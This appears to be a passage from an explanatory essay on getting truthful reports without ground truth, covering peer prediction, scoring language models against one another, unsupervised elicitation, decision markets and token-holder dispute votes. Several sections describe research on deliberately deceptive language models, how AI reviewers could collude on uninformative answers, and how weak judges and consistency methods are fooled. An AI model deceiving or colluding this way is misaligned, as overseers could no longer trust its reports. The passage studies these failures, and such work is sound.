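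Raters can coordinate their reports even when no visible feature divides the items evenly. They could put each item's description through the same hash function, which scrambles text into a number that looks random, and report whether the result is odd or even. People may not bother with this, but AI reviewers could do it very easily. Some experiments with human raters have found honest reporting under peer prediction, while another found collusion on uninformative answers.

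### When audits alone work better

The operator can often obtain some ground truth through random audits. For example, a teaching assistant can mark a few essays, or an expert can test a few programs. Gao and colleagues show that combining these audits with peer prediction can require more audits than auditing alone.

Suppose a careful review takes effort that Alice values at 0.03. An expert who is always right audits a fraction *p* of her reports and pays her by the multi-task rule, with the expert's verdicts in place of Bob's. On audited programs, she earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for reporting honestly and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for reporting the irrelevant feature. On all other programs, she receives a fixed payment whatever she reports. Careful, honest work is worth the effort if 0.3*p* > 0.03, so the expert has to audit more than 10% of her reports.

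Now suppose the operator replaces the fixed payment with payment for agreeing with Bob. For each program, Alice can expect

both honest: 0.3*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*) − 0.03
both reporting the feature: 0.5(1 − *p*).

Honesty pays more only if *p* exceeds about 56%. The payments for agreement gave Alice and Bob a reason to coordinate on the feature, and the audits have to outweigh that incentive. Shrinking those payments towards zero lowers the required rate back towards 10%.

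Gao and colleagues prove that auditing alone never requires more audits than combining audits with peer prediction, provided the raters would all earn more by reporting the low-effort signal when there are no audits and effort is ignored. Under fairly natural conditions, this holds for every mechanism of this general type that they knew of. Auditing alone also gives a stronger guarantee, because Alice's best strategy no longer depends on what Bob does. An earlier study by the same researchers found that such a system worked well for peer grading in a large class over three years. But the comparison with peer prediction counts only the number of audits and treats the rewards as free, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for cash.

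Peer comparison can still spread the effect of a few audits if it runs in one direction. In 2015, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed arranging students in a tree. Trusted graders check the students in the top layer, and peer prediction covers the layers below. If the top layer has a strong enough reason to be honest, the next layer does too, and so on down the tree. The comparisons then form a chain that ends in ground truth instead of a circle, though every student has to know which layer they are in.

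### Scoring language models against each other

Two language models that answer in full paragraphs will almost never match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, therefore measure whether one model's answer helps to predict another's. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A third party, usually a much smaller model called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read scores

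log P(other answer | own answer) − log P(other answer),

added up over the participants. In their example, the question is about a rule of legal evidence, and a participant called Eve gives an answer about mind-reading specialists. The expert gave Grace's answer a log-probability of −309.0 before reading Eve's and −325.4 afterwards, so Eve scores −16.4 for that comparison. The expert doesn't have to know the law. It only has to predict Grace better with a helpful answer than with a misleading one.

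By the first theorem, if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. The second allows different priors if there are many participants and experts and their priors are drawn independently from the same population. Both theorems cover a model that deceives on its own but not models that collude. They also assume that each model has a single private answer, which it can either report or disguise, so they leave out the easily obtained shared signals that caused the earlier mechanisms to fail.

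#### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to between 34% and 43%, depending on how long the training lasted. To undo the damage, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and scored them with an expert model of only 135 million parameters. They then trained the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This raised its accuracy to between 43% and 48%, recovering roughly half to three-fifths of the loss. Rewards from a model judge that rated the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

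This result is striking for such a small expert, but three of the four copies were honest. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can pass on the honesty of a mostly honest group.

#### Small experts and large models

In one test of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models tended to score higher. The test used a 7-billion-parameter expert and 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas.

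A separate test compared how well peer prediction and model judges could tell honest and deceptive versions of the same model apart. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who is too weak to work out most of the answer alone has to rely on informants, so a misleading informant does more damage to that juror's predictions and loses more points.

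For the same reason, larger experts are less useful. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, which means wrong answers tended to score slightly higher with the larger expert. A 7-billion-parameter model judge reached 0.24. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suggest choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth to set it up.

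A 7-billion-parameter expert also gave deceptive participants higher scores than honest ones when two or three of the four had instructions to deceive. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert still scored honest participants higher when the group was evenly split, but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

### One model that checks its own consistency

A single model can also take the place of all the raters. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label thousands of statements as true or false, then looked for the set of labels that fitted together best. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of labels the score

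*α* × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score goes up.

Labelling everything "true" makes each label easy to predict, much as always saying "safe" did for Alice and Bob. The second part of the score is meant to prevent this, since two different answers to the same sum, for example, can't both be right. When Wen and colleagues removed this part, the search almost always settled on a single label when judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, but rarely did so in a test of common misconceptions.

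They then fine-tuned models on the labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from other sources.

| Task | Accuracy with the method's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

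The method also worked for guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people find hard. Its accuracy was about 80%, close to the result with correct labels, while people managed 60%. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with the method matched one trained with human labels on average, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

These labels can only bring out ideas the model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, and its labels matched the reader's taste no more often than chance.

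Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, attribute the apparent supervision to the model's original training on large amounts of text, where it learned which answers tend to go together. Searching for a consistent set of answers uses that knowledge, so it works to the extent that the model's expectations fit the world. In their toy example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and no other pair of sauces is as common. The most coherent guess about a person is therefore mayonnaise on both, although mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on chips. If the model had learned a false picture of these habits from the text, the most coherent guess would reflect that picture.

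### When consistency picks out something else

A model's labels may also be consistent because they follow the wrong feature. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. They picked one solution from each pair at random and added a note that some character agreed with it. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less salient to the model.

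The team didn't test Internal Coherence Maximization, but they tested a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also tested probes, which look for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. On a collection of political claims, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct.

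Some questions have no factual answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political statements about what society ought to do, the methods labelled both with about the same confidence.

Having few bad examples also caused problems. When at least 99% of the computer commands used for training were safe, no method without labels ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger ranked the safe sequence higher 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining easy labels with consistency, or pooling many probes, helped in some tests but not reliably.

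Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. An operator using the same methods to look for lawbreaking that people can't recognise would have no such labels and might not notice a failure until it had caused serious harm.

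## Futarchy and markets that are settled by other markets

Peer prediction compares reports only with other reports. A prediction market can pay according to what later happens, which provides ground truth if its users can wait for the outcome. In futarchy, which Robin Hanson proposed around 2000, the government also uses such markets to make decisions. Ethereum Blog's *Introduction to Futarchy* (2014) gives the slogan as "vote values, but bet beliefs". Citizens vote on a measure of how well their country is doing. For each proposal, traders forecast that measure in two markets, one for the case where the proposal passes and one for the case where it fails. The government chooses the option with the higher forecast and cancels all trades in the other market.

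A company could use the same design to choose between an old coding model and a new one. It first picks a measure of truthfulness, such as the percentage of the model's safety reports that auditors find true over the next year. Tickets in the "new" market pay one cent per percentage point if the company deploys the new model, and the company refunds them if it doesn't. The "old" market works the same way for the old model. If "new" tickets trade at 92 cents and "old" ones at 88, the company deploys the new model. To judge a single claim, the company could use just one market. For example, it could accept a report that a program is safe if traders give the program at least a 95% chance of passing a later audit, and refund the bets otherwise.

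### The auditors and the refunds

The company still has to trust whoever measures the outcome. Someone with 100,000 tickets gains $1,000 from each extra point on the final score, so traders may try to bribe the auditors. Passing disputes to an arbitrator, or to a vote of token holders as the platform Polymarket does, adds another party whose honesty must be checked.

Some futarchies avoid auditors by using the price of a digital token to measure success. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to make "pass" tickets trade above "fail" tickets without creating matching value for token holders. Its remedies include human reviewers who screen proposals, so the scheme again depends on the honesty of the people involved.

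The refunds cause a different problem, because nobody is paid for being right about the option not taken. Suppose the markets forecast a score of 90 for the new model and 85 for the old one, but Alice knows that the new model would score only 80. The market pays her for reducing the squared error of its forecast. If she reports 80, the company keeps the old model and cancels the new model's market, and she earns nothing. If she reports 86, the company deploys the new model and she earns 10² − 6² = 64 points once it is scored. She earns the most by reporting a score just above 85, which gets the worse model deployed.

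In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, traced this problem to the fact that a market can score only the forecasts for the chosen action. The solution has two parts. The company must choose every option with some probability, however small, and it must divide each payment by that probability. If it picks option *k* with probability *φₖ*, the average payment for a forecast about *k* is

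*φₖ* × (score / *φₖ*) = score,

so Alice can't gain by changing which option the company is likely to pick. Say the company picks the market's favourite 99% of the time and the other model 1% of the time. If Alice reports 80, the company deploys the new model once in a hundred decisions and pays her 100 times the usual 100 points, an average of 100. If she reports 86, she averages 64. Honesty now pays better, at least for a trader who considers one trade at a time.

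According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the probabilities, provided they trust that none of them is zero. That trust is hard to maintain when the losing model might contain a back door, because the company would have a strong reason to break its promise. Traders who expected it to do so would go back to distorting their forecasts. The company could run the losing model on a sealed-off machine instead, but would then learn only how the model behaves there. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small probabilities make payments vary widely and expose the company to large worst-case losses.

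### The argument over causes

The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that futarchy also fails for a more basic reason. A price that applies only if a company fires its chief executive shows what traders would expect on learning of the dismissal, which can differ from what the dismissal would cause. If the chair is rumoured to hold a grudge, a dismissal would suggest that the rumours are true and that the chair might harm the company in other ways too. The price could then be low even though a replacement would do a better job. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised the same objection in 2015.

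Deployment decisions are vulnerable to this problem. If a developer releases models only when its private tests go well, traders will forecast a high score for any model it releases. If the developer then sees the high price and skips the tests, the price is no longer justified, because traders were relying on those tests to screen out bad models.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The operator will toss whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar for heads, and refund bets on the other. If traders find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a ticket on B costing *p* is worth

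0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × *p*,

since a B that always lands tails will lose to A and bring a refund. This is more than *p* at any price below a dollar. When Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction platform Manifold, set up such a market, the price of B rose to about 90%, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports.

No payout formula can fix this if the market cancels bets whenever the price ends too low. Two traders may agree about everything that would happen if the bets stood, but disagree about what would have happened if the operator had cancelled the bets and tossed the coin anyway. They would receive the same payment, so no payment could reveal their disagreement.

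#### Hanson's reply

Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and says he has considered it since 1999. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), he explains that the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes preventing this by announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade.

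In Bailey's market, B's true nature came out a day before the close, so the final prices could still lead to the right choice. Dynomight then proposed a version without this safeguard. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the operator reveals what B is. Until then, the price *U* of a B ticket satisfies

*U* = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41*U*),

which gives about 74 cents, well above A's 60. If the market closes first, the operator tosses the worse coin. That costs only one percentage point here, but the error can be much larger. If B had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin, the same equation would price it at 62 cents, still enough to beat A.

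A commenter on Dynomight's essay suggested that the bias mostly affects options with little chance of winning, because buyers become more careful when their own bids could trigger the toss. The 45% coin is a counterexample. Its buyers know that the operator would toss it if the market closed today, but they still pay 62 cents because they might get a refund later.

Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both of Dynomight's cases. For the second, he suggests opening a new market before each possible decision, with a choice of A, B or waiting. A ticket on B would pay only if the operator tossed B at that moment, and would be worth 59 cents. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept. This should improve forecasts of what happens without a proposal, but forecasts of what happens with it could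 still be biased.

#### A bias that traders create themselves

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can appear even when the market alone decides. Its example is a half-billion-dollar bronze bull that would make a country slightly worse off. Traders may believe the market would approve such a waste only if other traders had good news about the economy. "Approve" tickets then trade higher, the country builds the bull, and the traders' belief comes true.

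Random decisions help little if they are rare. If a market approves the bull in 90% of good times, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss lowers this only to 88%. The alternative is to settle bets only in the random cases and refund the rest. But suppose 1% of cases are random and officials otherwise follow the market 80% of the time. A bad contractor could then spend almost 160 times a contract's value to prop up its price and still expect to break even, because it would lose the money in only one case in 200. Dividing each payment by its probability, as Chen and colleagues require, would make those rare losses correspondingly larger, though only for a contractor rich enough to pay them.

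The evidence from practice is thin. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets inside Ford, some of which forecast how customers would rate a car feature if Ford tested it. Features with low prices did even worse than their prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test only promising ideas, but Ford may also have refunded bets on features it never showed to customers. On Manifold, a market-run player beat a human at rock-paper-scissors by four rounds to three, but a player choosing at random would win such a match about half the time.

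Dynomight and Hanson largely agree about the mathematics, and Hanson's remedies seem workable for a decision with a clear date and well-informed traders. The remedies are harder to apply when the question is whether a developer is honest, because the developer has the inside information and might trade to mislead.

### When a later price supplies the measure

Some claims will never get an audit, or not for decades. The company could settle today's tickets at the price of another market tomorrow, and tomorrow's tickets at the price the day after. Ignoring interest and risk, today's price would be

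*pₜ* = E[*pₜ*₊₁],

the price that traders expect tomorrow. If everyone expects 70 cents, then 70 cents is a fair price today. But 20 cents would be just as fair if everyone expected 20. Whether the program is safe doesn't enter into it, so any price from zero to a dollar can sustain itself forever. A fixed closing date doesn't help if the last tickets pay out at the closing price, because that price could be anything too.

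Now let there be a chance *h* each day that an auditor examines the program and settles the tickets on the result. If traders expect that result to be worth *v*, then

*pₜ* = *hv* + (1 − *h*)E[*pₜ*₊₁].

Suppose *h* = 1%, *v* = 20 cents and the price is 70 cents. Tomorrow's expected price must be about 70.5 cents to offset the risk of an audit, and its gap above 20 cents must keep growing by about 1% a day. By day 47 the expected price would exceed a dollar, which is more than a ticket can ever pay. Likewise, a price below 20 cents would eventually have to fall below zero. The price must therefore be 20 cents on every date, even though the audit may be months away.

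The equation has the same form as Atkinson and Peijnenburg's equation for a chain of fallible supports, with *hv* replacing *b* and 1 − *h* replacing *a* − *b*. Without audits, every link is perfect, which is the exceptional case where the far end of the chain still matters.

This argument holds only if traders are patient and trust that the audits will happen. Someone who sells at 70 cents earns only half a cent a day on average from the chance of an audit, and loses money in the meantime if the crowd pushes the price up. As with bets on a judge's opinion, the price also reflects any bias the auditor has.

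*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble without fundamental value. It also mentions a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so their success is weak evidence of how well a market would predict if its traders knew the results wouldn't affect their payment.

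### An experiment with urns

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, told traders that the market itself would settle their bets. Their "face value" hypothesis was that people might still bet on the facts, because the question is the only thing that everyone in the market can be sure the others have noticed. The rival possibility was Keynes's beauty contest, in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

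Six people played ten rounds. Each round, the researchers randomly split them into two markets of three and asked for the probability of drawing a black ball from an urn. Players received five random draws from the urn, one a minute, and could bet up to 1,000 points. One market paid according to the urn's true share of black balls, and the other according to its own closing price. Both closed at a random moment one to two minutes after the last draw, so that nobody could safely place a large bet at the end and profit from the price it set. Players started with £10 and gained or lost £1 for every 100 points.

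The self-resolving markets came closer to the truth, with an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the traditional markets. Most of that difference came from one round, in which the urn held 28% black balls. The self-resolving market closed at 24% and the traditional one at 72%. Without this round, the errors are almost equal, at about 0.013 and 0.014. Prices were equally volatile in both types of market.

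Twenty markets with the same six people can show only that self-resolving markets sometimes work. The instructions may have helped, since they described the closing price as the market's judgement in light of the draws. In interviews two days later, four of the six could clearly explain how the two payment rules differed. One of them had bet the same way under both rules because there seemed to be nothing else to base a bet on. Nobody in the experiment stood to gain from a false price, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the slightest sign of manipulation might end participants' habit of taking the question at face value.

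### Payment by a better-informed trader

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that gives traders a stronger reason to be honest. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report their own probability once. After each report, the market ends with probability *α*. It then scores all but the last *k* traders against the final forecast instead of the true outcome, and pays the last *k* a flat fee.

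The payment is based on cross-entropy, which measures how poorly one forecast predicts another. Let *r* be the final forecast, *q* a trader's own forecast and *q*′ the one just before it. The trader receives

*r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)).

When Alice moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, she earns about 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses about 0.26 if it is 30%.

Alice maximises her average payment by reporting the final forecast she expects. If the last trader will know everything she knows and more, that expectation equals her own belief. New evidence could move the forecast up or down, but if she expected it to move up on balance, she should already have reported a higher number.

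#### Why the last trader must be far away

Alice's report also influences the final forecast, which can make lying profitable. In an example from the paper, a trader's private evidence leads to a belief of either 49% or 99%, and the next trader has almost no evidence. Leaving out the comparison with the previous forecast, a trader who believes 49% and reports it scores about −0.69. If the same trader claims 99%, the next one also reports about 99%, and the first trader scores about −0.06. The lie scores higher because agreement on a confident forecast scores better than agreement on an uncertain one.

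Srinivasan and colleagues therefore make sure that at least *k* other traders, each with independent evidence, report between Alice and the end. Their evidence drowns out her lie. The most by which she can shift her own expectation of the final forecast away from her true belief is

¼ × [(1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*)] × (1 − *δ*)ᵏ,

where *δ* reflects how informative each trader's evidence is at a minimum, and *η* is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence, whether the claim is true or false. This limit shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.

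Suppose each trader runs an independent test that is right 80% of the time, which makes both *δ* and *η* equal to 0.2. Starting from even odds, an honest trader can expect to earn about 0.19. By the paper's formulas, 22 later traders are enough to limit the expected gain from lying to 0.01. If the tests are right only 60% of the time, the same guarantee requires 114 later traders, and an honest trader can expect to earn only about 0.02.

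This equilibrium is approximate because traders may still gain slightly by lying. Honesty becomes strictly best when *k* is large enough, but the operator must know how finely the traders' evidence varies to calculate that value. With *k* = 22 and *α* = 1%, the market collects 100 reports on average, and each trader has about an 80% chance of receiving a score instead of the flat fee. The last 22 traders are paid the same whatever they forecast, but none of them knows this when reporting.

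#### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires rational, risk-neutral traders who share prior beliefs and know this about one another. Each piece of evidence must lead to a different forecast, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones saw. Every trader must have some evidence, but none can have conclusive evidence.

The traders' evidence must also be independent given the truth. Copies of one model would violate this condition because they share mistakes, and the market would reward whichever copy reported a shared mistake first. The proof also does not account for the effort of gathering evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and call for tests of the mechanism. They also allow a simpler ending, where the operator puts *k* trusted forecasters last, so the chain stops at a group of judges.

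Honesty is still only one equilibrium. In another, everyone repeats the same number, but then nobody improves on the previous forecast, so every scored trader except the first earns zero. This makes the uninformative equilibrium less attractive than it was when the operator paid reviewers for matching.

A group that shares its winnings could still profit by exaggerating its forecast. The intermediate reports cancel out of the group's total, so it earns what one trader would get for moving the forecast from its starting point to the last scored report. If the first trader jumps from 50% to 99% and everyone else repeats it, the group earns about 0.64, while an honest group whose evidence supports only 80% earns 0.19. Scoring against a fixed final forecast at least limits the gain. If the operator instead scored each report against the one an even number of places later, traders could alternate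 between 0% and 100% and all earn infinite rewards.

#### Manipulating the final price

In a market that settles on its closing price, a manipulator can keep buying until the price suits them. In an ordinary prediction market, other traders would profit by betting against the manipulator because bets eventually settle on the facts, but here they have no reliable reward for doing so.

With a random stop and a single final forecast, a manipulator has to report last to set that forecast directly. If 5 of 100 traders are manipulators, one of them reports last in about 5% of markets. Manipulators can also mislead later traders, who take every report as honest. With the 80% tests, each false report of "safe" multiplies the odds of "safe" by four. But among 95 honest traders, correct reports outnumber mistaken ones by 57 on average, so five lies would rarely change the result. Someone who could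 enter 60 times under false identities, a form of Sybil attack, could reverse it.

The first honest traders also need a reason to expect the rest to be honest, and even a small chance that facts will settle the market gives them one. If it is certain that only the last forecast will count, the traders' only reason to be honest is that they expect one another to be.

#### Adding a chat

Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose that traders also publish their evidence. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money. After a set time without trades, a random draw decides which side wins, and the chance that "true" wins equals the final price. A trader who has found a way to crash a supposedly safe program would first bet against its safety, then post the steps in a public chat. Others could reproduce the crash, the price would fall, and the trader's bet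 would gain value.

The draw has no connection to the facts, so this market could also settle at any price that everyone expected. The proposal relies on traders expecting one another to follow the evidence in the chat, and assumes that nobody can prove a false claim there. An organiser who controlled all the players could set the price at will and collect a limited sum from the automated dealer that takes the other side of their bets. But anyone could read the chat and see that the evidence didn't support the price.

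## Token-holder votes that settle disputed prediction markets

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction platforms, runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs on the blockchain hold the traders' money and pay the winners automatically, but they can't detect real-world events, such as two countries signing a peace deal. They need an outcome oracle, a service that reports what happened to a blockchain market. Polymarket mostly uses an oracle called UMA, which settles disputed questions by a vote among the owners of its digital token.

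### From a bond to a vote

Polymarket's documentation sets out the procedure.

1. Once the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits an answer, such as "yes", and posts a bond of typically $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the answer by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. After a challenge, a proposer submits a new answer and a second challenge window opens.
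4. If someone challenges that answer too, the question goes to UMA's token holders. They can debate it online for a day or two, and then vote for about two days. Votes count by the token, not by the person.

This kind of outcome oracle is "optimistic" because it accepts an answer unless someone objects. The bonds are meant to discourage careless answers and objections. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, an earlier version of the same documentation, whoever wins the vote gets their own bond back plus half of the loser's.

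Consider the second challenge, which leads to the vote. A challenger with no bet on the market gains $375 if the voters agree and loses $750 if they don't. With a probability *q* of winning, the challenge pays if

375*q* > 750(1 − *q*),

so the challenger has to be more than two-thirds sure. A trader who would also collect $10,000 in winnings needs only a 7% chance. Small markets therefore depend on strangers who are fairly confident, while large ones attract challenges that will probably fail.

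### Guessing how the others will vote

Voters who end up in the minority lose some of their tokens to the majority, as Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains. Let a voter gain *g* for siding with the majority and lose *l* for siding with the minority, and let *m* be the probability that the majority says "yes". Then the voter can expect

voting "yes": *mg* − (1 − *m*)*l*
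voting "no": (1 − *m*)*g* − *ml*.

Suppose a voter gains *g* for voting with the majority and loses *l* for voting against it, and *m* is the probability of a "yes" majority. The expected payoff from voting "yes" then exceeds that from voting "no" by (2*m* − 1)(*g* + *l*), so "yes" pays better whenever *m* is above one-half, regardless of what actually happened. If *g* and *l* are both $10, a voter who is certain that the answer is "no" but sees a 70% chance of a "yes" majority expects to gain $4 by voting "yes" and lose $4 by voting "no".

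The scheme's designers count on the truth being the easiest answer to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever answer stands out. If every newspaper reports that Brazil beat Japan, a voter has no reason to expect the others to say Japan won. The designers' assumption is much like the "face value" hypothesis that Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested with urns. But UMA's voters can communicate, and they can also look to Polymarket's own guidance, the habits of large token holders or the current market price. If they all followed the price, it would in effect settle the market. Always voting "yes" would also be an uninformative equilibrium here, as it was for Alice and Bob.

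Token holders have another reason to vote honestly: their tokens would lose value after a false ruling, because nobody will pay for an outcome oracle that gives false rulings. This reason is weak for a small holder. Suppose someone owns $10,000 worth of tokens, a false ruling would halve their price, and this person's vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result. Voting honestly then protects $5 on average, less than the $8 difference between the two votes in the example. Large holders have more votes and more to lose, so some concentration of ownership could help, as long as they don't also hold large bets on the outcome.

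### Augur's fork

Augur, an older prediction platform, lets its users abandon a dishonest majority. *Augur* (2015), the platform's white paper, describes how holders of its token, called Reputation, dispute an answer by staking tokens on a different one. To replace the current answer, they must add a bond of

2*A* − 3*S*,

where *A* is the total stake on all answers and *S* is the stake already on the new one. This leaves the new answer with twice as much behind it as all the others combined. If one token backs "no", it takes two to switch the answer to "yes", three to switch it back, then six, twelve and so on. Holders can pool their tokens to fill a bond, and those who end up on the winning side earn a fixed return from the losers' stakes.

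Once a bond reaches 0.02% of all tokens, the next round must wait for a new weekly window, which gives honest holders time to raise money. Seven more doublings take the bond past 2.5%, and Augur then forks. For a yes-or-no question, it splits into three versions, in which the answer is "yes", "no" or "invalid". Holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of the three. The version that receives the most tokens determines the outcome of the original bets, but all three can keep running new markets.

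Tokens earn fees only from markets in their own version. *Augur* argues that traders won't bet in a version that has just ruled falsely, so the tokens there will become worthless. A holder who picks the true version keeps something of value even if most other holders pick a false one. In an ordinary vote, the same holder would lose tokens for being in the minority.

The ground truth in this scheme is what future traders know for themselves about the disputed event. They don't have to testify, because they judge the outcome by choosing where to trade. This works best for public facts such as election results. If the question were whether a program contains a hidden back door, traders would know no more than the token holders did. Traders also have to coordinate, since each wants to trade where others do, and a false version of the fork might survive if popular exchanges and wallets supported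 it. Still, buying a majority of future traders is harder than buying a vote, because they have no tokens in the dispute and anyone can become a trader.

### Buying control of the vote

Suppose 20 million UMA tokens normally vote, and their owners are all honest. An attacker who buys slightly more than 20 million other tokens at $1 each can outvote them. This doesn't cost the full $20 million, because the attacker can sell the tokens afterwards. If the false ruling cuts their price by 40%, the loss is $8 million. In general, the attack pays if

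*W* > *npd*,

where *W* is the profit on the bets, *n* the number of tokens bought, *p* the price of each and *d* the fraction of that price the attacker loses on resale.

Suppose the attacker has bought 15 million "yes" tickets at 10 cents each, for $1.5 million. A false "yes" makes them worth $15 million, for a profit of $13.5 million on the bets, or $5.5 million after the loss on the tokens. Buying on this scale would push prices up, and a real attacker would need a market with enough people on the other side. But each token bought from an honest voter also removes an opposing vote, so slightly more than 10 million of those tokens would be enough. An attacker who already owns a large share would need to buy even fewer.

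Augur's fork raises *d* to one if traders abandon the false version. The attacker then loses the whole $20 million, which makes the same attack unprofitable, but it would be profitable again if the bets were worth $30 million. Tokens can protect bets only up to some fraction of the tokens' value, and neither system automatically raises that value when traders bet more.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

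In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, co-inventor of the Ethereum blockchain, described a cheaper attack known as "P + epsilon". *P* is the voter's normal reward for siding with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. Suppose *P* is $10, voters in the minority get nothing, and the true answer is "no". A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes "yes" and ends up in the minority.

| One voter's choice | If most others vote "no" | If most others vote "yes" |
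|---|---|---|
| "No" | $10 | $0 |
| "Yes" | $11, from the briber | $10 |

Voting "yes" now pays better whatever the others do. If all the voters see this, "yes" wins, everyone collects the usual $10, and the briber owes nothing.

To make the promise credible, the briber locks the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically. With 1,001 voters, the briber must deposit $5,500 to cover the worst case, in which 500 of them vote "yes" and lose. A larger reward for agreement raises the deposit, to $50,500 if the reward is $100, but a successful bribe still costs the briber nothing.

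Voters could defend themselves by agreeing that just under half of them will take the bribe. "No" would still win, and the briber would have to pay out almost the whole deposit. But this takes a lot of organisation among people who are supposed to vote independently, and each of them would rather be in the half that gets $11. A fork is a better defence because it changes the payoffs in the right-hand column. Holders who stick with "no" keep tokens that still have some value, while those who join a false "yes" majority may be left with worthless ones. The briber would then have to pay voters when the bribe succeeds as well as when it fails.

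### Disputes about facts and about wording

The clearest complaint about a false ruling concerns a $7 million market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* treats it as a forerunner of later disputes. UMA's voters settled it as "yes", although the two governments had not concluded a deal and did not sign one until the end of April. One holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes from three accounts. A quarter isn't enough to win, so other voters must have voted the same way, perhaps to avoid being in the minority. Polymarket acknowledged the result went against its users' expectations, but gave no refunds.

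In most of the other well-known disputes, people largely agreed about what had happened. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes one in which traders had bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others said it wasn't one without a tie or a matching set. Challengers disputed both answers, and token holders voted "no". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that later that year, traders disagreed about whether Polymarket's own American platform was "live" when only a small group of testers could use it.

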